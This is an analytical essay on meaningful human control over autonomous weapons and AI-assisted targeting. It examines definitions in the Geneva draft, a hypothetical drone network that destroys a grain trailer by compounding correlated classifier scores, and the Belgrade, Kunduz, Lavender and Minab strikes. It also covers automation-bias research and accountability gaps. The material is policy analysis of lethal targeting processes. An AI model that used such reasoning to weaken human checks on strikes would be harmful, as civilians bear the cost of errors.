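The Geneva draft of June 2026 distinguishes between approving a list of targets and approving a category and area. Sari reports that its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes any system for which the people behind an attack have determined the specific target or group of targets, but includes one for which they have only set out potential targets or their characteristics. Under this wording, the brigade has an autonomous weapon when it authorises strikes on two types of launcher, but not when it approves nine particular launchers.

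That line is sensible for buildings, but launchers move. If one of the nine has left its position and the drones find a similar launcher three kilometres away, the network has to determine whether it is the same one. For Sari, recognising a target that people have already chosen isn't selection. That seems right when the target stands alone, but in a valley with twenty identical launchers, deciding which one is number seven comes close to choosing a target.

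The word "group" is also loose. A commander might claim that "the launchers in this valley" are a group, so that the category-and-area set-up no longer falls under the definition. According to a UN transcript, one delegation suggested writing "specific group of targets", which would bring the text closer to the American directive. That would help, but people would still have to agree on whether twenty launchers scattered over a valley are specific enough.

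### What the table leaves out

A table like this records where people can affect a strike, but the number of entries can be a misleading measure of their control. When the watch officer approves each strike, people act at five points: the search area, the target types, the minimum score, the approval and the button. Under retasking they act at eight: the search area, the target types, the minimum score, the closing time, the ranking, the agreement between the brigades and two buttons. Anyone who counted these touchpoints, as Britain calls them, would conclude that people control the retasking network better.

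Judging how strong a point of control is requires asking whether a different decision there would have changed what the network hit, and whether the person knew enough to decide differently. The approval of a single strike does well on both, at least if the officer has time to look. Reversing the ranking of the two launcher types might change only the order of the strikes. The table doesn't record what difference each decision could make or what the person knew. It also describes the brigade when it is working well, and can't show whether a tired officer in the third week of fighting still looks at the pictures before approving a strike.

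Bode proposes that armed forces first map how people and machines work together, and then judge where it is acceptable to rely more on the machine. She suggests that such reliance may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets, and recognises that the judgement is ultimately ethical. Two governments could therefore map the same network in the same way and still disagree about where that reliance is unacceptable.

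The column on who set the criterion also has a weakness, because it treats two different cases alike. The commander set the closing time and can say exactly what it is. The engineers chose the pictures used to train the classifier to recognise launchers, but none of them wrote the rule it uses, and probably none could state it. Sari adds that if a system keeps adjusting its target profiles or its required level of certainty, it becomes unclear whether the system is applying a person's definition of a target or making a new one.

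Some behaviour doesn't belong to any row because it appears only when the parts work together. Suppose a grain trailer looks a little like a launcher, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.6 each time a drone films it. While the drones fly fixed routes, one of them passes the trailer once or twice a day and nothing happens. When the network can retask the drones, it sends them back to doubtful objects, so all six go to film the trailer.

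The classifier treats each repeated look as if it were new evidence. A score of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5, that the object is a launcher, and the classifier multiplies the odds from each look. After two looks the odds are 2.25, a score of 0.69. After five they are about 7.6, a score of 0.88. The sixth look brings them to about 11.4, a score of 0.92, which is above the commander's minimum. The pairing program then assigns a munition, which destroys the object, a grain trailer.

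The mistake is to treat the six looks as independent. The same software judged the same trailer six times and was wrong in the same way, so the last five looks added almost nothing. But each rule seems reasonable alone, since it is sensible to look again at a doubtful object, to gain confidence from repeated sightings and to require a score of 0.9. An investigator could name the person behind each rule without finding anyone who had decided to attack trailers. To the watch officer, six drones gathering over a field would have looked like careful checking.

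Engineers could fix this by counting repeated looks from the same software as one, or by requiring a different kind of sensor to confirm the target. But they would have found the problem only by testing the whole network with harmless vehicles in view, because the drones, the classifier and the munitions would each have passed separate tests. The Pentagon's directive already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but a network that borrows eight munitions from another brigade at noon is no longer quite the one the testers examined.

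## What happens to human checks when they fail or are rushed?

The valley network struck a grain trailer because it treated six looks by the same software as six separate pieces of evidence. Target staffs were making this kind of mistake long before they had such software, by counting officers who repeated the same earlier judgement as separate checks. This matters for the descriptive claim that people shape a strike through many decisions before anyone launches a weapon. If most of the officers only pass along what somebody earlier wrote down, the process contains fewer decisions than an organisation chart suggests.

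American officials publicly explained how their forces came to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015. The evidence on Gaza since 2023 and on Iran in 2026 is weaker because it comes mostly from anonymous officers and officials, and some of it conflicts.

### The wrong building in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which stood about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, described the mistake to Congress that July (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

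The CIA had proposed the target and knew its street address, but a bomber crew needs coordinates. An intelligence officer looked at three maps, none of which marked the directorate, and estimated its position with methods that soldiers learn for finding their way on land. These methods give only an approximate location, and the officer settled on the embassy. The target folder then went through several reviews:

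- Officials at the CIA held three meetings about the nomination, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building.
- Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff found no warning in the folder and assumed that the location was right.
- They compared the folder's coordinates with a database into which an analyst had entered those same coordinates, so the two matched.
- Staff looked for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby. Every database still had the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.

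Some American officials had visited the new embassy, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. One intelligence officer, who had heard of the nomination by chance, remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. He called the task force in Naples three days before the strike and that evening found information that supported his view, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he got back, he learned that the building was on that night's list and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Officers in Naples thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

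John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, told the same hearing that the crucial mistakes came in target development and that the bomber crew "did exactly what it was told to do". He said senior officers normally ask whether a target is legitimate, how it serves the campaign and what harm an attack might do, but not how its location was worked out (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*).

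Belgrade therefore strongly supports half of the descriptive claim. People working weeks before the flight decided what the bombs would hit, and the crew could do almost nothing to change that. But the later reviewers were deciding whether the directorate was worth attacking. They took the building's identity from the folder, so their reviews don't count as several confirmations of the target.

Tenet and Hamre both had an interest in calling the bombing an accident, and the Chinese government did not accept their explanation. Their account is still believable, partly because it embarrassed them. Hess reported in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (2000) that Tenet had warned about the state of the databases two months before the bombing. Hamre suggested that folders should describe how analysts located the target, which would let a reviewer question the method.

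### Four checks and one database

An invented example helps explain why so many reviews achieved so little. Suppose 1,000 target folders each contain a serious error, and four reviewers check every folder in turn. Each reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors that reach them. If they work independently, 200 errors get past the first reviewer, 40 past the second, 8 past the third and 1.6, or 0.16 percent of the original errors, past the fourth.

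Now suppose that all four reviewers rely on the same database, which has the right entry for 80 percent of these places. The first reviewer finds the 800 errors that the database can reveal. The other 200 folders match the database, so they look correct to all four reviewers. Twenty percent of the errors get through, 125 times as many as with four independent checks.

Real staffs fall somewhere between full independence and fully shared blind spots, but even a small overlap lets many more errors through. If the four reviewers share the database's blind spots for a tenth of the errors and work independently on the rest, about 21 in 1,000 errors get past all four, and 20 of those come from the shared tenth.

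In the bad case, a fifth reviewer using the same database would catch none of the 200 errors, while someone who doesn't use the database and notices only half of all errors would catch about 100. In Belgrade, an American diplomat who had been to dinner at the new embassy would have helped more than another review at headquarters. Having several databases didn't help because they all contained the same old address.

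### A correct list that the crew couldn't see

US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* describes how an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) on 3 October 2015. The crew was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners, and meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to several American officials, and staff had correctly entered it on the no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list during the strike.

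John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, gave more detail at a press briefing that November. The crew entered the coordinates of the intended target, but the aircraft's system at first pointed them to an open field. They looked for a building that fitted the description they had heard over the radio and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that did have the no-strike list, and nobody there noticed the match.

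In Kunduz, the crew overrode a machine that ended up being right, whereas Bode and many others worry that people will follow a machine that is wrong. The crew watched the building through their sensors the whole time, which is the kind of last look that supporters of control over each attack want. But they could see only its shape. They needed to know it was a hospital, and that information was in a database on the ground.

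Stopping the attack also took a long time. The crew began firing at about 2:08, MSF staff started calling American officials at about 2:19, and the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. In the 19 minutes after the first call, the message moved through several levels of command, and at first nobody was sure who was shooting. No ground troops were close enough to see which building the gunship was hitting, according to Bangor Daily News' *Pentagon strike on hospital in Afghanistan not a war crime* (2016). Investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later reported 42.

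General Joseph Votel, who released the findings, blamed human, process and equipment failures, along with fatigue and a high tempo of operations, Lincoln Daily News reported. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) called for written procedures on the no-strike list, backup communications for when a system fails, and a review after every strike on a building. It also recommended that a headquarters that keeps the authority to approve a strike should bear the risk too, instead of "delegating the risk to subordinate units".

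### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a program called Lavender for the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. After that, the officers said, commanders stopped requiring a thorough examination of each name. An officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

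If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were errors, 3,700 people were wrongly listed as militants. Checking each person's sex would catch only a few of these errors. At 20 seconds per name, officers could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or a working week for five people. These estimates go beyond the testimony, because nobody has published how many names were checked that quickly or whether the error rate in the sample held for the rest of the list.

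The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Software that cross-references intelligence can produce a ranked list of names, and the army was describing what its orders require, while the officers were describing what they did. The officers took part themselves and gave detailed testimony, though some had reason to play down their own role. No independent investigator has compared their testimony with the army's records. The 20-second check is therefore credible but unproven as a general practice.

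Even if the officers were right on every point, commanders had already made large decisions. They chose to rely on the list after the sample, accepted its error rate and, according to the same officers, allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. The descriptive claim would then be true of the commanders but not of the officer with 20 seconds, though an organisation chart would show a human decision in both places.

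### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound.

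The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on a school in Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said in October 2026 that the report had been nearly complete for months and that officials planned to withhold it until at least after the elections. Public information about the strike comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN, and from commercial satellite images.

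Those pictures show walls and separate entrances between the school and the compound by about 2017, and pictures from the next year show a football pitch and children's play markings. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a program that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reportedly reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database, so it still listed the building as a military site when planners drew up their first strikes.

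It is harder to tell what the planners saw. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the *New York Times* found that they had used satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the school, so they should have shown it too. The planners' images may have been older or less clear than the sources remembered, or somebody may have mistaken the school for part of a base.

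The software's role is also in dispute. American staff used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven and combines more than 150 sources of data. Some Central Command staff relied on it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg, but it did not do so before this strike. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, insisted that humans approved the strike.

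According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, CNN's sources said that the targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources blamed "expediency" and said it had contributed directly to the strike on the school. Bloomberg instead reported that staff expected a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the older databases and the staff who relied on Maven never looked there, but only the Pentagon's records can show that.

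Maven's record at recognising objects probably has little to do with Minab. Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions such as poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Those figures are worrying when the software is looking for camouflaged lorries, but the school had stood in the same place for a decade, and a person with a recent photograph could have recognised it.

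The Pentagon had also cut the people most likely to ask for that photograph. It once had around 200 staff working to reduce civilian harm, and former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated about 90 percent of the work. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one before the command rehired a handful. Officials told Bloomberg that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

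Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. A check seems to have been feasible well before the strike, because the school was a fixed building that had been on file for years and the Trump administration had itself demanded an opening assault of that size. These facts weaken the defence the American government could offer, that the first day of a war leaves little time to check.

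Since the strike, Palantir has added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* described a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Like the diplomat in Belgrade, an outside map could help because it doesn't depend on the Pentagon's own records. Software that rereads a database with no record of the school would add very little.

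The table separates what people got wrong from faults in systems, and both from what nobody has established.

| Case | What people did wrong | Faults in databases, software or equipment | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | An officer used an unsuitable method to locate the target; reviewers didn't ask about it | Databases had the embassy's old address | Whether the bombing was deliberate, as some in China believe; the American inquiry found no sign of it |
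| Kunduz, 2015 | The crew chose the wrong building; headquarters missed the match with the no-strike list | The crew couldn't readily consult the list; some equipment failed | The exact number of deaths |
| Gaza, from 2023 | By the officers' account, commanders accepted a known error rate and minimal checks | By the same account, about one name in ten was wrong | Both allegations, and how common the short checks were |
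| Minab, 2026 | Staff left the record uncorrected; by CNN's account, commanders disregarded warnings | The analyst's note was in a system with no link to the target database | Whether Maven proposed the site, and who should have verified it |

### Twelve minutes or seventy-two seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign. In 1999, NATO attacked a little over 900 targets in 78 days, or about 12 a day. The comparison is imperfect, because staffs had prepared many of the Iranian targets over years and air campaigns usually open with a rush. Still, the daily number was more than eighty times higher, and the checks have to be done at some point.

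Part of the gain comes from preparing target lists faster. Staff used to need hours to propose targets and check that each suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in minutes with Maven. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match a targeting operation that had needed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody has published how long a person spent on each Iranian target before approving it, which would be much more useful to know than the number of strikes.

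More strikes lead to more errors even if the error rate stays the same. Hamre told Congress that the embassy was the only case among more than 900 targets in which staff had misidentified a target during its development. At that rate, 1,000 targets a day would produce about one such mistake daily. When Hamre testified, 14 incidents of unintended damage were still unexplained, so the true rate may have been higher.

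Suppose, with invented figures, that a headquarters has 25 reviewers who each work eight hours a day, giving it 12,000 minutes of review time. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day, each gets 12 minutes. If it nominates 10,000, each gets 72 seconds, and the headquarters would need 250 reviewers to give each of them 12 minutes.

In twelve minutes, a reviewer can open a recent satellite image and notice a football pitch, but in 72 seconds they can only read the summary and perhaps glance at the picture the software attached. Rushing therefore worsens the shared-database problem, because looking for evidence elsewhere is the first step a hurried reviewer skips.

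The headquarters could divide the time unevenly, for example by giving 20 minutes to each of the 500 most doubtful nominations. That would use 10,000 minutes and leave about 13 seconds for each of the other 9,500. This is sensible if somebody can tell which targets are doubtful. The database listed the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and nothing in the record suggested a school, so it might well have been among the 9,500.

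### How people review a machine's advice

Psychologists call people's tendency to rely on a machine's advice when other evidence should make them doubt it automation bias. It can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't raised an alarm. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both errors in a 1999 experiment with simulated flights, in which volunteers with a usually reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring than volunteers who had none. The officials' account of Minab, in which staff waited for Maven to find the outdated records, describes the second error.

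The clearest numbers on trained professionals come from medicine. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast X-rays for signs of cancer. Each X-ray came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and the most experienced 46 percent.

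Experience helped, but even the best group gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Radiologists reading X-rays are a fairly close match for analysts studying drone images, since both interpret unclear images for a living, but the radiologists were not under fire and no adversary was hiding the tumours.

In a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects decisions to kill. Volunteers saw a quick series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or not. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, and had to say whether it showed an enemy and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, yet most people who heard it disagree reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent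 to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

The volunteers were not soldiers and had seen each image for less than a second, so they had good reason to doubt their own memory. The experiment reasonably approximates the situation of an officer who has a few seconds, but it is limited in what it can show about an analyst who has an hour and a folder of material.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on who is most likely to rely too much on AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a human analyst and some with advice from an AI. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore leave officers more trusting of AI than before, though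 the participants were members of the public and the researchers measured their existing knowledge instead of training them.

In two experiments published in 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in criminal cases with help from a supposed AI that was sometimes wrong. People judged less accurately when they saw the wrong advice before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. An army could therefore have officers record what they think a building is before the software shows them its label. In Minab, an officer with a recent photograph and no label might have written down "school", but that check takes longer than 72 seconds.

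## Does spreading control out weaken the limits on autonomous weapons?

The strikes on Belgrade and Minab suggest that people don't always make the decisions an organisation chart assigns to them. But even if every officer in the targeting cycle worked carefully and had plenty of time, critics of the distributed view would still deny that decisions made before a launch are enough.

### Every weapon has a commander

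In 1944 Germany launched thousands of V-1 flying bombs at London. Engineers designed and tested the bomb, senior officers chose the city, and launch crews set a counter that made each bomb dive after a certain distance. People made decisions at every stage, though none of them could aim at anything much smaller than a city. If human control requires only that people make decisions throughout the process, then the V-1 was under human control, and so is every other weapon that has had a designer, a doctrine and a commander.

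An autonomous weapon passes such a test just as easily. Shany and Shereshevsky's typical case is a drone that circles over a battlefield, finds its own targets and fires missiles at them. People only design the drone and decide to send it there. A supporter of the distributed view could count both the design and the decision as control.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the Dutch councils behind the "wider loop", AIV and CAVV, reserved the term "fully autonomous" for weapons designed to work without any human control. Such weapons would carry out the whole targeting process, starting with setting the military objective. The Dutch government rejected them in advance, but it gave up very little by doing so, because its own advisers had thought it unlikely that any state would want one.

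The best reply is that the councils asked for more than the presence of people. They endorsed three conditions from a working paper by CNAS (2015). People must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure the force is lawful. Engineers must test the weapon realistically, and its users must be properly trained. The V-1 crews wouldn't have met these conditions, because they did not know what their bombs would hit.

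These conditions exclude the worst cases, but they don't specify how much information is enough. The councils' later report, AIV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), came closer by accepting "far-reaching autonomy" only if the mission is short, the area is limited and people have clearly defined the targets, but it gave no limits in hours or square kilometres. The councils also wrote that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the decision-making process control should come. A staff that followed only this advice would respond to a more autonomous weapon by planning more thoroughly, when it might do better to shorten the flight or choose another weapon.

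Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* defends counting the early decisions on different grounds, warning that a narrow idea of control overlooks chances to build control in earlier. Its example is a campaign planner who authorises strikes only in remote areas. This is a good reason to impose limits early and to examine whoever set them, but it doesn't help anyone decide when there are too few limits.

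The objection therefore defeats the simplest sufficiency claim, that careful human decisions across the cycle are enough. It doesn't defeat a more demanding version, roughly Roorda's, that those decisions are enough if whoever launches the weapon has good reason to expect its effects to be lawful. The descriptive claim is also unaffected, since it isn't about how much control is enough.

### When everybody did their job

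Suppose five people prepare the launch of a weapon that searches for its own target: an engineer, a lawyer who reviews new weapons, an intelligence officer, a planner and the commander. Each accepts a 2 percent chance that their own part contains a mistake bad enough to send the weapon into a civilian vehicle. If the five chances are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. Nobody agreed to that combined risk, and if the weapon hits a bus, each of the five can honestly show that they accepted only a 2 percent risk.

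In the problem of many hands, many people contribute a little to a bad result and nobody answers for all of it. The Dutch councils denied in 2015 that autonomous weapons would create such an accountability gap, at least while people still decide whether to deploy them. They expected accountability to shift to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it. A commander breaks the law by deploying a weapon without being certain enough that it will stay within the law.

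This reply is strong because it makes one person answer for the whole 10 percent. It also means that the "wider loop" depends on a single decision much more than its name suggests. But a court would need more than proof that the commander decided last, and the proof required depends on the kind of responsibility.

| Kind of responsibility | What someone must prove | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
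| The commander's own crime, under the treaty of the International Criminal Court | The commander meant to commit the crime, or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events | Most scholars think that knowingly taking a risk isn't enough for this court, though it can be enough under national laws |
| Command responsibility, under the same treaty | Subordinates committed crimes; the commander knew or should have known, and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent them, punish them or report them | A weapon isn't a subordinate, and a commander can't punish it |
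| State responsibility, under customary law | The state's armed forces, or others acting on its instructions, broke the law of war | Harm alone doesn't prove a violation, and victims often struggle to sue a foreign state |
| Strict liability of the state, which the Dutch councils suggested in 2021 | The weapon caused the damage, for example through a technical defect | It would need a new treaty, and it wouldn't cover harm from lawful attacks |

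Command responsibility is of limited help because it depends on a subordinate committing a crime. If an operator deliberately used a Harpy against civilians and the commander ignored reports of it, a court could convict the commander. But none of the five people in the example committed a crime, so the commander had none to prevent or punish.

The commander's own recklessness is a more promising basis. The councils gave two examples: using a weapon in a kind of situation it was not developed for, and leaving it to badly trained operators. They compared the second with a case from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, in which a claims commission held Eritrea responsible for bombing Mekele airport because it had used "utterly inexperienced" pilots. That was a finding against a state, not a criminal conviction, but it shows that a decision made well before an attack can lead to legal responsibility,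 which gives the distributed view some support.

By 2021 the councils were less confident. They conceded that quite possibly nobody would be legally liable for a harmful result, because each person had properly performed their own role, as the five people did. The councils suggested strict liability for states, which space law treaties already impose for some activities. States have more money than soldiers do, and the threat of paying gives a ministry a reason to fix its whole process.

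In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that a state's payment cannot substitute for criminal trials, because payment repairs damage whereas a conviction condemns the act. They quote the Nuremberg Tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They are right that payment and conviction serve different purposes. But if nobody was reckless, a court has nobody it could justly punish, and this can happen with any weapon. A long series of reviewers approved the Belgrade strike, for example, and no machine had chosen that target.

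*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people who work with swarms of robots, draws on Ekelhof to make the same point that scattered responsibility was already normal in military practice. It proposes a table of roles in which each person answers for what they had the ability and authority to do. An operator, for example, would answer for monitoring the swarm and deciding when to intervene, and mission logs would show whether they did. This would improve most inquiries. In the example of the five people, though, the table would close the gap only if somebody's role included adding up the risks.

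The strength of the objection depends on why one wants human control. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that some people want it so they can trace a bad outcome back to a person, while others mainly want to preserve human intent. Upstream decisions aren't sufficient for the first group unless the military names someone responsible for their combined result, but they might be for the second. Either way, the objection strengthens the case for scrutinizing upstream decisions, because an inquiry that looked only at the launch would miss the work of the engineer, the lawyer, the intelligence officer and the planner.

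### Forces without a targeting board

Nearly all the evidence for the distributed view comes from NATO and its members, and the best of it concerns planned strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the wider loop largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during an operation. Self-defence is harder still, because a board has no time to meet. If a ship's crew detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, they have 67 seconds before it hits.

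Defenders can reply that staffs make the decisions for hurried strikes in advance, and NATO's tables of who may approve what illustrate this. They can add that almost everybody accepts autonomous weapons for self-defence anyway. The Dutch councils accept far-reaching autonomy against incoming projectiles, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it for defending bases and vehicles if an operator supervises and can abort. A commentary in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that at superhuman speeds a system may work better without a person in the loop.

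The reply is right about the weapons, but Ekelhof left them out of her argument because they bypass the targeting process. Engineers and commanders decided in advance to limit such a gun to incoming missiles, so early decisions still matter here. But an operator can also stop the gun, so the example doesn't show that early decisions would be enough alone.

Many forces may lack NATO's procedures altogether. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of at least 89 militaries using air defence systems. NATO has 32 members, so at least 57 of those militaries are outside it. Azerbaijan, a non-member, used the Harpy in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Islamic State, which presumably had no validation board, flew drones in many of its attacks in 2017.

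If control lies in an organisation's process, the same Harpy could be under human control in one army and not in another. Defenders can accept this, since a rifle is also safer with a trained soldier than with a child. But it causes trouble when governments offer the distributed view as an international standard, because each would have to trust other governments' procedures without being able to see them. States don't even have to share the results of their legal reviews of new weapons.

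This objection limits the descriptive claim more than the other objections do. People shape strikes through many early decisions in forces that follow procedures like NATO's, but the evidence doesn't cover everyone who buys or builds autonomous weapons. The scrutiny claim still holds for those forces, though they may have kept no records for an investigator to examine.

### What armies learned to accept

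Air defence systems are the oldest large-scale example of machines that select and engage targets, so they provide a history of what happened to human control over several decades. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 of them. They also looked closely at four cases of failure:

- In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.
- In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine.
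- In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran.
- American Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Bode and Watts concluded that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it. Their remaining role was "minimal but impossibly complex", because they had to judge a fast machine's output under great pressure. Experts recognised the problem and armed forces changed some of their tactics, but nobody seriously asked whether to stop adding autonomous features. Bode and Watts think this established an unspoken norm about how small a part operators may play, and that this norm has undercut the Geneva talks taking place at the same time.

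Their evidence for the change in the operator's job is stronger than their evidence for the norm. Four failures can't show how often operators fail, since they chose cases where something had gone wrong. An unspoken norm is also hard to prove because states haven't announced it. In the three airliner cases, people took part in the decision to fire, so these cases are at least as much a warning about relying on a person at the last step.

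Bode and Watts nevertheless consider control at the point of use decisive. They argue that a person there has real control only if they understand the situation, how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, and if they can question what the machine reports. They add that training is necessary but can't overcome every difficulty. An airliner crew's best protection might therefore be a well-informed operator, and preparing one takes designers, trainers and commanders.

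The Dutch councils' 2015 report openly uses the reasoning that worries Bode and Watts. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. The councils replied that people had used weapons without perfect, up-to-date knowledge since the invention of the catapult. This is a fair answer to a demand for perfect knowledge, but if a new weapon is acceptable whenever it leaves people only slightly less informed than the last one they accepted, the standard can keep falling without anyone deciding that it should be low.

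The distributed view makes it easier to remove a human check, because a force can point to the others that remain. The valley brigade could do this when it moved from approving each strike to approving a category and an area. The official wording may not reflect the change either. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* notes that every version of the Geneva text has referred to human judgement or control. Those words could stay the same while operators did less and less.

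Practice can also improve. NATO now tracks civilian casualties as part of its assessments, and collateral damage estimates have given staffs a reason to reject strikes they might once have approved. The history of air defence is therefore a reason for caution about the sufficiency claim, but it doesn't refute it. The descriptive claim also still holds, though the history shows that people can stay in the process while their decisions matter less.

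Later research has looked beyond air defence. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told British parliamentarians that he and Bode would soon publish a study of loitering munitions, which circle before they strike, as the Harpy does. He urged the government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already in widespread use. Bode's 2025 work on shared agency extended the concern to software that only recommends targets. An essay at E-International Relations made a similar point about remote warfare, in which small compromises of human control gradually become acceptable.

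### After the launch

Amoroso and Tamburrini's sharpest criticism of the Dutch approach is that it gives a weapon "unrestrained autonomy after deployment". A state owes civilians a duty of care, but once the weapon is flying, the state may have no one who can influence what happens. They are especially worried about the Harpy, because an enemy can move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital while the weapon is still searching.

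In the Dutch parliament, the GroenLinks party made a related demand that people be at least "on the loop", meaning that they watch the weapon and can step in. The government replied that autonomous weapons were under meaningful human control if people used them responsibly, but that fully autonomous weapons were not. This didn't address the demand, because under the councils' definition, nobody could stop an ordinary autonomous weapon's attack after deployment.

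The limits on area, time and target still apply, so "unrestrained" is too strong. But those limits can't adjust to anything the staff failed to foresee, as with the drone over the main road.

The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander can avoid the danger by using such weapons only where the conditions for a permissible strike are sure to hold. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines the control a commander would need. There must be an order that brings about the result in all relevantly similar situations, and the result must not happen without that order. Suppose the intended result is "the Harpy destroys a radar and no civilians die". Launching it over a sea that holds only enemy warships could meet the definition, but launching it over a town with mobile radars couldn't, because a radar might be beside a school.

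Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the definition but point out how much the commander has to know. The commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they expect, and that confidence falls when the area is crowded, the enemy is trying to surprise them, or machines are reacting to one another. Image-recognition software has also mistaken school buses for ostriches in tests, a kind of error a commander would be unlikely to anticipate.

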